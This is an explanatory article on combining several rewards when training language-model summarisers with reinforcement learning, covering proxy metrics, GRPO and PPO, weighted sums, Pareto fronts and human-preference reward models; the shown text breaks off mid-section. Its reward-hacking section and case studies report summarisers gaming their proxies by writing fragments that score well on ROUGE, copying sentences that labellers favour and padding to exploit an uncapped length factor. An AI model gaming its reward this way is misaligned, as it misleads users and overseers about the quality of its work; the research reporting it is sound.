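# Combining several rewards when training language models to summarise, and how one quality is traded for another

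## What a summariser is rewarded for, and how several rewards become one

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to write a short text that keeps the important content of a longer one. Most current systems are language models, programs that write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. A model first learns to write by imitating large amounts of human text. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own summaries, a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring text more likely.

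People want a summary to be true to its source, contain what matters, read well and be short. Developers score these qualities separately, then combine the scores because reinforcement learning can only maximise one number. A summariser trained on the combined score usually improves in some respects and often gets worse in others.

### The qualities, and what stands in for them

The usual terms for summary quality come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which people rated the output of 16 summarisers on 100 news articles, from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities. Faithfulness, which *SummEval* and many other papers call consistency, means that the source supports everything in the summary. Relevance, or salience, means that the summary contains the source's important content, and the raters deducted marks for padding. Coherence means that the sentences fit together,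 so that the summary is more than "a heap of related information". Fluency covers the grammar, capitalisation and readability of each sentence by itself. Length needs no raters because a program can count words.

Raters find these qualities hard to keep apart. The three experts in the study agreed poorly at first (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and reached 0.71 only after a second round spent reviewing their disagreements. Paid crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. Definitions also vary between papers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) looked at three papers that had language models grade fluency on the SummEval data. One used the original definition but mixed in "disfluency" (a speech disorder), another invented its own definition, and the third gave none.

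Human ratings are too slow and expensive for a training run that produces many thousands of summaries, so developers use proxies, which are automatic scores that stand in for a direct measure of the quality people want.

The oldest common proxy is ROUGE, which measures word overlap between a summary and a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Developers mostly treat ROUGE as a measure of relevance, though it is a weak one. Fabbri and colleagues ranked summarisers by each automatic score and by expert ratings, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. ROUGE-L reached 0.24 for relevance and 0.07 for coherence,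 even with eleven references per article. ROUGE-1 did better on relevance, at 0.41.

The references are part of the problem. On CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries, the experts gave the human-written references 3.26 for coherence and 4.47 for faithfulness. They gave 4.16 and 4.98 to a program that copies the first three sentences of the article. Many references were bullet points strung together, and some contained links or teasers for other articles, so a summariser that learns to match them learns those faults too.

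The usual proxy for faithfulness is an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The article is the premise, and the summary, or each of its sentences, is the hypothesis. The estimated probability of "true" can be used directly as the reward, without a reference summary. But this reward measures only whether the article supports the summary, so "The article is about a library" can score well for an article about a library, even though it tells the reader little.

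UniEval covers all four rated qualities with a single model. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, turned each quality into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and computed the score from the probabilities that the evaluator gives to the two answers:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

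To train UniEval, its developers took good summaries and damaged them by rule. To make a summary incoherent, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and to make it irrelevant, they replaced several. To make it unfaithful, they changed names and numbers or replaced words with their opposites, and to make it disfluent, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words. On the SummEval ratings, UniEval's scores had rank correlations with human judgements of 0.58 for coherence, 0.45 for faithfulness, 0.45 for fluency and 0.43 for relevance, well above ROUGE's on every quality.

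These scores have two weaknesses as rewards. The evaluator was trained on artificially damaged text, and Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, avoided such data for their own evaluator because real summarisers often make other kinds of error. The four scores also overlap. When Zhong and colleagues trained a version on relevance alone, its scores correlated more strongly with people's coherence ratings (0.54) than with their relevance ratings (0.46), so adding the relevance and coherence scores may count much the same thing twice.

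Extractiveness, the amount that a summary copies word for word from its source, is neither good nor bad in itself, but it explains a good deal of what happens in training. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, defined the standard measures. Their procedure goes through the summary from left to right and at each position marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the article. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in such runs. Density adds up the squares of the run lengths and divides by the number of words in the summary, so that long runs count for more:

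$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f}|f|^2$$

Here |S| is the length of the summary and |f| is the length of a copied run. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. If the same seven words were copied from seven separate places, coverage would stay at 0.7 and density would fall to 0.7. If they were copied as one unbroken run, density would rise to 4.9. For length, Grusky and colleagues used the compression ratio, which is the number of words in the article divided by the number in the summary.

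Density was one of the best predictors of faithfulness in the SummEval data, with a tau of 0.65 against the expert ratings. This is because a sentence copied whole from the article can hardly contradict it. A reward for faithfulness therefore also rewards copying to a considerable degree.

### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it may write. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert describes the loop that nearly all such methods share, which runs as follows for a summariser.

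1. The policy samples one or more summaries of an article. Because it draws words at random according to its probabilities, the summaries differ.
2. The scoring program gives each summary a reward.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which expresses how much better than expected the summary scored.
4. An update changes the policy's internal weights so that summaries with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Then the loop starts again with other articles.

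The methods differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in output i receives the same advantage. The update multiplies this advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1 so that one lucky sample cannot change the policy much. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs per problem, and *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 8 summaries per article.

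The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network, called the value model, to predict the reward from each point in the text. PPO uses that prediction, instead of a group average, to compute the advantage. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so GRPO saves a lot of memory by not using one.

GRPO counts only differences within a group, so if all eight summaries of an article contain false statements, the least bad of them still gets a positive advantage. Doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation doubles as well. If the eight summaries score almost the same, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes a trivial difference count as much as a large one. Lambert also discusses this side effect in the book version, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

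A summariser trained with GRPO may grow wordier even when no score in its reward favours length. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each output, so a long bad summary receives a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one. *OR Else* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a corrected version meant to remove an optimisation bias that can favour longer outputs.

Most training runs also include a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the model it started from. (The letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, who gave their names to a measure of the difference between two distributions.) A frozen copy of the starting model serves as reference. In PPO the charge comes off the reward at each token:

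$$r_t = r_{\text{score}} - \beta \, \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

The numerator is the current policy's probability for the token, given the text so far, and the denominator is the reference model's. A token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model lowers the reward by 0.69β. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and subtracts a similar term in the objective; *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. For a summariser, the penalty helps protect qualities that no proxy measures, such as grammar, because the starting model already writes grammatical sentences and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from it.

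### The weighted sum

With several scores per summary, some rule has to turn them into the single r that these formulas need. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$r_i = w_1 r_i^{(1)} + w_2 r_i^{(2)} + \dots + w_M r_i^{(M)}$$

Song and colleagues call this the default way to extend GRPO to several objectives. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most work on training language models for several goals reduces the rewards to one number in a similar way, though some methods change the reward weights during training and others combine the updates instead of the rewards.

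Take an article which reports that a town council has voted to close its library in March to save money, and that opponents plan to go to court. Suppose the policy samples three summaries. The full one gives the vote, the date, the reason and the planned challenge. The short one reads "The council will close the town library in March to save money." The headline reads "Court halts library closure", which is false. With invented but plausible scores between 0 and 1, two sets of weights give these totals:

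| Summary | Faithfulness | Relevance | Brevity | Total at 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | Total at 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.80** | 0.74 |
| Short | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 | **0.80** |
| Headline | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable, and a developer would struggle to justify choosing one over the other. Yet moving a tenth of the weight from relevance to brevity makes the short summary score higher than the full one. In GRPO, the advantage of the full summary drops from 0.79 to 0.33, while that of the short one rises from 0.62 to 1.03. Over thousands of training steps, the two sets of weights produce different summarisers.

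A weighted sum also lets a gain in any quality make up for a loss in another. With the first set of weights, a loss of 0.1 in faithfulness lowers the total by 0.04, and a gain of 0.2 in brevity raises it by the same amount. Nothing in the formula marks faithfulness as a quality that should not be traded away. The stated weights can also mislead, since a score that varies widely between samples has more influence than its weight suggests.

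Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the usual way of setting weights a "semi-blind manual process". An engineer guesses the weights, trains the model, looks at its behaviour, and repeats with adjusted weights until the result seems acceptable. That result may be far from the best available, because the engineer has tried only a handful of combinations. Doubling a weight also does not double the corresponding quality. They also object that the engineer ends up settling a trade-off that should be decided by the people who will use the system.

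### What fixed weights cannot reach

Training can sometimes improve one quality of a summariser without making another worse. If one summariser is at least as good as another on every quality and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and there is no reason to prefer the dominated one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, so moving along it to improve one quality always makes another worse. The shape of the front determines whether a weighted sum of rewards can find every point on it.

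Consider three summaries of different lengths, scored on relevance and brevity. The long one gets 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for brevity, the short one gets 0.1 and 0.9, and the medium one gets 0.45 on both. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The medium one lies slightly inside the straight line between the other two, so the front curves inward.

| Weight on relevance | Weight on brevity | Long | Medium | Short |
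|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.45 | **0.74** |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.45 | **0.58** |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.50** | 0.45 | **0.50** |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.58** | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.74** | 0.45 | 0.26 |

The medium summary never wins at the weights in the table or at any weights between them. If it had scored 0.6 on both qualities, the front would bulge outward and the summary would win whenever the weight on relevance was between 0.375 and 0.625.

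Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The weights fix the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum pushes that line outward to the last attainable point. When the front of attainable points curves inward, that last point is at one of its ends. *ParetoHqD* (2025) makes the same observation about training data, where only the endpoints of such a front have the highest total.

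Lu and colleagues conclude that static weights provably fail for language models too, but this needs qualifying because a policy may choose at random. A policy that writes the long summary half the time and the short one otherwise averages 0.5 on both qualities, which beats the medium summary's 0.45. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every random policy is available, the attainable averages form a convex set, one without inward curves, and that fixed positive weights can then find every Pareto-optimal policy. The proof covers problems with finitely many situations and actions. In a related setting, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with K objectives a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough.

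A good average does little for someone who reads a single summary, because the mixture produces either a long text or a bare headline, never the balanced summary. Hayes and colleagues distinguish cases where the user benefits from the average over many outcomes from cases where the user benefits from each outcome separately. Summarisation is usually the second kind, as is their example of a patient, who cares about one course of treatment and would object to a random choice of medicines. Qiu and colleagues illustrate a practical difficulty that remains even with mixtures. Where the front is a straight line, one set of weights gives every point on it the same total, so the weights cannot steer the policy to any particular balance.

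Rules that are not sums behave differently. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues favour, minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any quality from its best attainable value. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.225 for the medium summary and 0.4 for each of the two extremes, so the medium one wins. Multiplying the two scores would also choose the medium summary, because its product is 0.20 and that of each extreme is 0.09.

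### Reward hacking, and three ways to lose a quality

All this arithmetic assumes that the scores are accurate. Reward hacking means raising the reward while making the intended result worse. A summariser whose only reward comes from an entailment classifier can score close to the maximum by copying the article's opening sentence, even if that sentence doesn't contain the news.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant, so almost any proxy can be hacked in principle. The theorem does not show whether a given training run will hack its proxy, but *Open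 Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reviews evidence that strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy tends to harm the goal it stands for.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains why a proxy that looked good beforehand can fail during training. It may correlate well with the true goal on the starting model's outputs, but the correlation can break down as optimisation moves the policy towards other outputs. UniEval's correlations with human ratings could break down in this way. They were measured on summaries from systems built between 2017 and 2019, before UniEval existed, so none of those systems had learned to score well on it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model helps because it keeps the policy closer to text on which the proxy still works.

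When a summariser gets worse at something during training, reward hacking is one of several possible explanations, and the remedy depends on the actual cause.

**A real conflict** exists when no available summary does better on both qualities, however well the developer measures and combines them. For example, a nine-word headline cannot hold as much information as a 45-word summary. *The Summary Loop* (2021) measured this difference by blanking out words in an article and having a model fill them in using only the summary. The model filled 73% of the blanks correctly from news summaries averaging 45 words and 48% from nine-word headlines. The paper calls this score coverage, but it does not measure copying. People wrote both the summaries and the headlines, so the difference was not caused by a reward. The developer can only choose a point on the front or find a stronger model that moves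 the front outward.

**A faulty proxy** gives high scores to the wrong text. Jain and colleagues had three people rate three systems' summaries of 100 news articles. They rated GPT-3, a general language model working without training examples, highest, at 4.80 out of 5, followed by BRIO at 4.65 and T0 at 4.27. On ROUGE-L, GPT-3 scored lowest, with 22 points against 28 for BRIO and 27 for T0. Training on ROUGE-L would reward a model for moving away from the summaries people preferred. Changing the weight on ROUGE-L would change the amount of damage, but only a better measure would remove the cause.

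**A faulty combining rule** can lose a quality even when every score is accurate and a better-balanced summary is possible. Examples are the medium-length summary that no fixed weights select, and a sum in which a small gain in brevity offsets the penalty for a false statement. The developer can keep the scores but has to change the weights or the formula.

Human ratings of the trained summariser are the main way to tell these causes apart. If raters find more false statements while the entailment score rises, the proxy is at fault. If the scores agree with the raters, and a different rule restores the lost quality without lowering the others, the rule was at fault. A loss that persists under accurate scores and several rules looks like a real conflict, at least for that model. The causes can also occur together. For example, a summariser that starts to copy whole sentences under a faithfulness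 reward really does make fewer errors, but it may also be exploiting a classifier that doesn't measure whether it chose the right sentences, and the weight on relevance may be too low to prevent this.

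## Word overlap, saliency and entailment: the first combined rewards

Most neural summarisers of the mid-2010s learned only to predict the next word of a human-written summary, given the article and the summary's preceding words. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, saw two problems with this. In training the model always continues a human text, but in use it has to continue its own, so its errors accumulate. Next-word training also penalises wording that differs from the reference summary, although an article has many good summaries. ROUGE tolerates some variation in wording and order, so they used ROUGE-L as a reward.

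### A ROUGE reward mixed with next-word training

For each article, their program wrote two summaries. It drew one, $y^s$, at random from the policy, and built the other, $\hat{y}$, by taking the most probable word at every step. The second summary set the standard for the first, much as the group average does in GRPO:

$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t)$$

Training minimises this loss. If the random summary scores higher than the other one, the bracket is negative, and the update makes the random summary more probable. Paulus and colleagues then added the ordinary next-word loss:

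$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}$$

They set γ to 0.9984, which mainly corrects for the large difference in size between the two losses. The high value therefore doesn't show that the training was almost pure reinforcement learning.

They compared three ways of training the same network on CNN/DailyMail. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

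| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | **41.16** | **39.08** | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | **7.04** | **7.45** |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed model's summary of the same article scored 44. A ROUGE-2 reward led to a different problem, with summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

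This is a faulty proxy rather than a real conflict, because relevance fell while the score meant to track it rose, and the mixed model did better on readability and relevance together. The next-word loss worked much like the KL penalty in later systems, except that it pulled the policy towards human-written summaries instead of a frozen copy of the starting model.

The mixed model could still write false statements. Its summary of the Button article contains the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the eleven races in the article concern two other drivers, Hamilton and Rosberg. Nobody rated the summaries for faithfulness, so a well-formed false sentence could go unpenalised.

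*Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) added a second reward to this model for novelty, measured as the share of word sequences that do not occur in the article. According to *Point-less* (2019), this measure favours very short summaries, so it needs a correction for length. Compared with the 2017 mixed model, the share of new four-word sequences rose from 29% to 47%, and ROUGE-L rose from 36.9 to 37.4. But experts recruited by Fabbri and colleagues later rated a version of this system last of all the summarisers on all four qualities, with 3.27 out of 5 for faithfulness and 2.28 for coherence. The system also included an extra language model, so the reward may not be the only cause. Still, neither ROUGE nor novelty would have penalised a statement for being false.

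### Saliency and entailment

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, kept the mixed loss and worked on the rewards. Their first new reward, ROUGESal, is ROUGE-L with a weight η on each word, so that important (salient) words count for more:

$$P = \frac{\sum_{\text{matched}}\eta(w)}{\sum_{\text{generated}}\eta(w)} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\sum_{\text{matched}}\eta(w)}{\sum_{\text{reference}}\eta(w)}$$

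P is the precision, R is the recall, and the reward combines the two. Suppose the reference is "The council will close the library in March". One summary has "school" instead of "library", and another has "to" instead of "will". Each matches seven of the eight words, so ordinary ROUGE-L gives both 0.875. If "council", "close", "library", "school" and "March" each have a weight of 0.5 and the other words 0.1, the summary with "school" gets 0.79 and the one with "to" gets 0.96.

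The weights came from a small network trained on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions whose answers people had marked in the text. Pasunuru and Bansal reasoned that the phrases people ask about are the important ones. The network found the marked answers with only 16.87% accuracy, so the weights were rough, but they seem to have helped. In a check based on the fill-in-the-blank questions that came with CNN/DailyMail, the ROUGESal model reproduced 64.7% of the important words, compared with 60.7% for the model trained with a plain ROUGE reward.

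The second new reward, Entail, used a classifier to estimate the probability that the reference summary entailed each generated sentence, then averaged these probabilities. Using the whole article as the premise instead worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from short premises. Later systems do reward entailment by the source document. Because Entail relies on the reference summary, it gives little reward to a true and useful statement that the reference omits.

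Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores because they claim so little. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied the score by a length factor:

$$\text{Entail} \leftarrow \text{Entail} \times \frac{\text{tokens in generated summary}}{\text{tokens in reference summary}}$$

With a 50-token reference, a fully entailed ten-token summary now receives a reward of 0.2 instead of 1. But the formula has no upper limit, so the policy can make up for unsupported sentences by writing more. For example, a 100-token summary with an average entailment of 0.5 receives the same reward as a fully entailed 50-token summary. A cap at 1 would have removed the incentive to exceed the reference length.

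### Does alternating the rewards remove the weights?

Pasunuru and Bansal trained on two rewards by switching from one to the other with each mini-batch (the small set of examples used for a single update). They chose this over a weighted sum because they wanted to avoid finding the right scales and weights.

A short calculation shows what this does. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the directions in which the two rewards push the model's internal weights θ, and let α be the step size. After one mini-batch of each kind:

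$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, g_1(\theta) + \alpha\, g_2(\theta + \alpha g_1) \approx \theta + \alpha\,(g_1 + g_2)$$

With small steps, alternating equally between the two rewards gives almost the same update as the plain sum $r_1 + r_2$, where both weights are 1. Using the second reward in three mini-batches out of four would give weights of 1 and 3. The schedule therefore sets the weights, and alternation has the same difficulty as a weighted sum when the Pareto front curves inward.

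Scale also remains a problem, because the reward that varies more between summaries has more influence. They used the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates by running averages over both kinds of mini-batch, so it does not even out the two rewards. The mixed loss has a further weight, γ, which was 0.9985 for ROUGE, 0.9995 for ROUGESal and 0.9999 for Entail. The share of next-word training was therefore fifteen times as large with the ROUGE reward as with Entail.

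Two years later, Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020) conceded in *DORB* that alternation "still needs careful tuning of the mixing ratio". They also tried picking the reward at random for each update. For writing questions about a text, random choice and alternation gave nearly identical results (both had a ROUGE-L of 46.75), as expected if all that matters is how often each reward is used.

Their replacement was a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and favours those that have worked well. It chose which reward to train on next based on how all the scores were progressing on held-out data. Crowd workers rated the relevance of the resulting questions at 4.56 out of 5, against 4.40 for alternation, with almost no change in coherence. The gain is modest, and the task was not summarisation. This method also still involves weights, because the simpler of the two bandits they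 tested maximises the average of the rescaled scores, which means choosing to weight them equally. They did not compare either approach with a tuned weighted sum because, they argued, trying 100 weights for each of n scores would take 100ⁿ training runs.

### What the two rewards gained

Pasunuru and Bansal reported these results on CNN/DailyMail. METEOR is another score of overlap with the reference, but it also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

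| Reward | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None (next-word training) | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entail | 36.44 | **20.15** |
| ROUGESal | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE and Entail | **37.13** | 19.94 |
| ROUGESal and Entail | 37.10 | 20.02 |

The two new rewards together beat the ROUGE reward by 0.44 points of ROUGE-L, but ROUGESal alone accounts for 0.34 of that. Entail contributed more when paired with plain ROUGE. Its high METEOR score may partly reflect length, since the length factor rewards longer summaries and METEOR often favours them. In the data of Fabbri and colleagues, the system with the longest summaries also had the highest METEOR score. Pasunuru and Bansal gave no summary lengths that would show whether length raised Entail's score.

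Differences of half a point are weak evidence of quality because ROUGE correlates poorly with human ratings. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) also found this for summarisers that write their own sentences. The difference was clearer on DUC-2002, an older news collection that the models had not been trained on, where training with the two new rewards gave a ROUGE-L of 35.52, compared with 32.72 for the ROUGE reward.

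People also compared summaries of 100 articles from the model with both new rewards and from the pointer-generator network of See and colleagues, an earlier summariser trained without any reward. They preferred the new model on relevance 55 times to 34, with 11 ties, and on readability 54 times to 33, with 13 ties. This shows that the new system as a whole was better than the old one, but not that two rewards are better than one, because nobody compared the combined model with the ROUGE-reward model.

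The later expert ratings have the same limitation, but they are encouraging. Fabbri and colleagues' experts rated a model from this paper above the pointer-generator on all four qualities: relevance (3.83 against 3.55), faithfulness (4.82 against 4.65), coherence (3.44 against 3.29) and fluency (4.86 against 4.79). Extra copying does not explain the gain in faithfulness, because density was slightly lower (25.3 against 26.1). It isn't quite certain which model the experts rated, because Fabbri and colleagues describe it as trained with alternating rewards but label it ROUGESal, the name of the single-reward version.

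### Two recent summarisers trained with GRPO

Recent systems use much stronger language models and mostly state their reward weights. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to summarise several documents at once. A larger model lists the main topics of each source document and of the summary, and a program measures how similar the topics are in meaning. To calculate topic coverage, the program takes each source topic's similarity to the closest summary topic and averages the results. For topic precision, it compares each summary topic with the closest source topic instead. The topic reward is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, averaged over the source documents. For scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the harmonic mean is 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.6. Because the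 harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, a summary cannot easily make up for poor coverage with high precision.

In early trials, some summaries grew to five times the target length. Li and colleagues therefore used a second reward that falls as the summary's length in tokens, L, moves away from the target:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}} - L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

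A summary of exactly the right length gets a reward of 1, and one of twice that length gets 0.37. To set the weights, they divided 1 by each reward's standard deviation on a sample of the training data, doubled the result for the topic reward, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This accounts for differences in scale between the rewards, which alternating between them does not. They chose the doubling by judgement and tuned it on held-out data.

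On the news collection Multi-News, the topic reward gave a ROUGE-L of 18.97 and a topic coverage of 0.540, while a ROUGE reward gave 19.19 and 0.533. Combining the two gave higher scores on both measures than either reward alone, at 21.55 and 0.543. On scientific papers, the combination raised ROUGE-L by less than 0.1 over the ROUGE reward alone.

Within the topic reward, there was a trade-off between precision and coverage. On the scientific papers, training on precision alone raised precision from 0.567 to 0.578 and lowered coverage from 0.558 to 0.545. Training on coverage alone lowered precision to 0.555 and did not improve coverage, which was 0.554. These differences are small. Every reinforcement learning run included the length reward, so the experiments do not show how it affected the summaries' content. People did not rate the summaries for quality. A language model compared them,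 but it was told to choose the summary that better matched the topics of the sources, which is close to what the reward already measured.

Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, summarised conversations between several people. Their reward was a weighted sum of BERTScore, ROUGE, closeness to the reference length and a grade from a language model, in the proportions 1 : 0.5 : 0.3 : 1. BERTScore compares the words of the summary and the reference by numerical representations of their meaning, so a paraphrase can score well. On Chinese customer-service dialogues they left out the grade and switched on the other rewards one at a time. The smaller of their two models gave these results:

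| Rewards in use | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 43.40 | 76.58 |
| BERTScore | 41.85 | 83.10 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE | 48.90 | 83.22 |
| BERTScore, ROUGE and length | **49.20** | **83.28** |

Training on BERTScore alone lowered ROUGE-L by 1.55 points. Adding the ROUGE reward raised it by 7.05 without lowering BERTScore, so the earlier loss did not come from a real conflict between the two scores. The length reward added only 0.3. All three rewards compare the summary with the same reference, which may be why they worked well together.

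The language model's grade is based on four criteria: coverage of key information (40%), correct reading of what the speakers imply (30%), faithfulness (20%) and conciseness (10%). Faithfulness therefore nominally makes up about 7% of the whole reward. The grader's instructions are inconsistent, because a line below the percentages ranks faithfulness above the reading of implied meaning.

For a model that reasons before it writes, adding this grade to the other three rewards lowered ROUGE-L from 47.58 to 46.43 and BERTScore from 74.67 to 73.32 on English chat messages. But the share of claims that a separate classifier judged to be supported by the dialogue rose from 69% to 84%, and the score from a model trained to predict human preferences rose from 0.49 to 0.67. If the classifier is right, the summaries became much more faithful and lost only a little overlap, a trade most readers would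 accept.

Mei and colleagues did not have people rate the summaries, however. On the same two automatic measures, the trained model also beats the human-written references, which score 75% and 0.50. They conclude that their summaries are more coherent and useful than the "noisy" references. That may be true, given the faults of other reference summaries, but the model would also score higher if it had learned a style that such evaluators rate highly.

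## Human preference as a single reward, and summaries that grow longer

The summarisers described so far learned from scores that a developer chose and combined. Another approach is to show people several whole summaries of the same text, ask which is best, and train a network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model outputs a single number, so nobody has to set weights explicitly, but people's choices still imply them. For example, a person who picks a complete but slightly inaccurate summary over an accurate but thin one has put relevance above faithfulness.

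### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model from OpenAI, with human preference as the reward. Hired labellers saw four summaries of a CNN/DailyMail article or a Reddit post and picked the best. The main model for each dataset learned from 60,000 of these choices, most of them collected during training, and was subject to a KL penalty.

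Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Its copying was selective. 78% of its news summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did so when the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:".

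The instructions partly explain the copying, because they told labellers to mark down information that was not in the text and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset and found 29 accurate for news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained only to imitate the references. A third model, trained first to imitate the references and then on the human choices, copied much less and had higher ROUGE scores. However, only 20 and 11 of its summaries were accurate, and labellers preferred the copying model about three times out of four.

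The labellers' working habits probably also mattered. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that they could work very quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". They could spot a copied sentence in seconds but had to read the source to check a paraphrase. They even preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the author's own summary 97% of the time, although such openings are often greetings and background. The same preference in news is weaker evidence of this shortcut, because Fabbri and colleagues' experts also rated an article's first three sentences above the reference summary. Two of the OpenAI researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four about 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time.

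This was a faulty proxy because the human judgements themselves were faulty. A more accurate reward model would only have predicted the labellers' habit better.

### Better comparisons of Reddit summaries

A year later the same group kept the method but changed how it collected the choices. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labellers by the hour, trained them, answered their questions in a chat room and regularly checked their work. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each of two summaries before seeing the post, then compared the summaries. On comparisons that researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

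The dataset contained 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author. The researchers kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the influence of length. They collected 64,832 comparisons.

The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, conciseness and style, but warned that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". In one difficult case, a woman had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress and organising her bridesmaids. One summary covered both worries but said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first summary and three the second.

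The reward model turns such choices into numbers. It gives each summary a reward r, and training adjusts the rewards so that this formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

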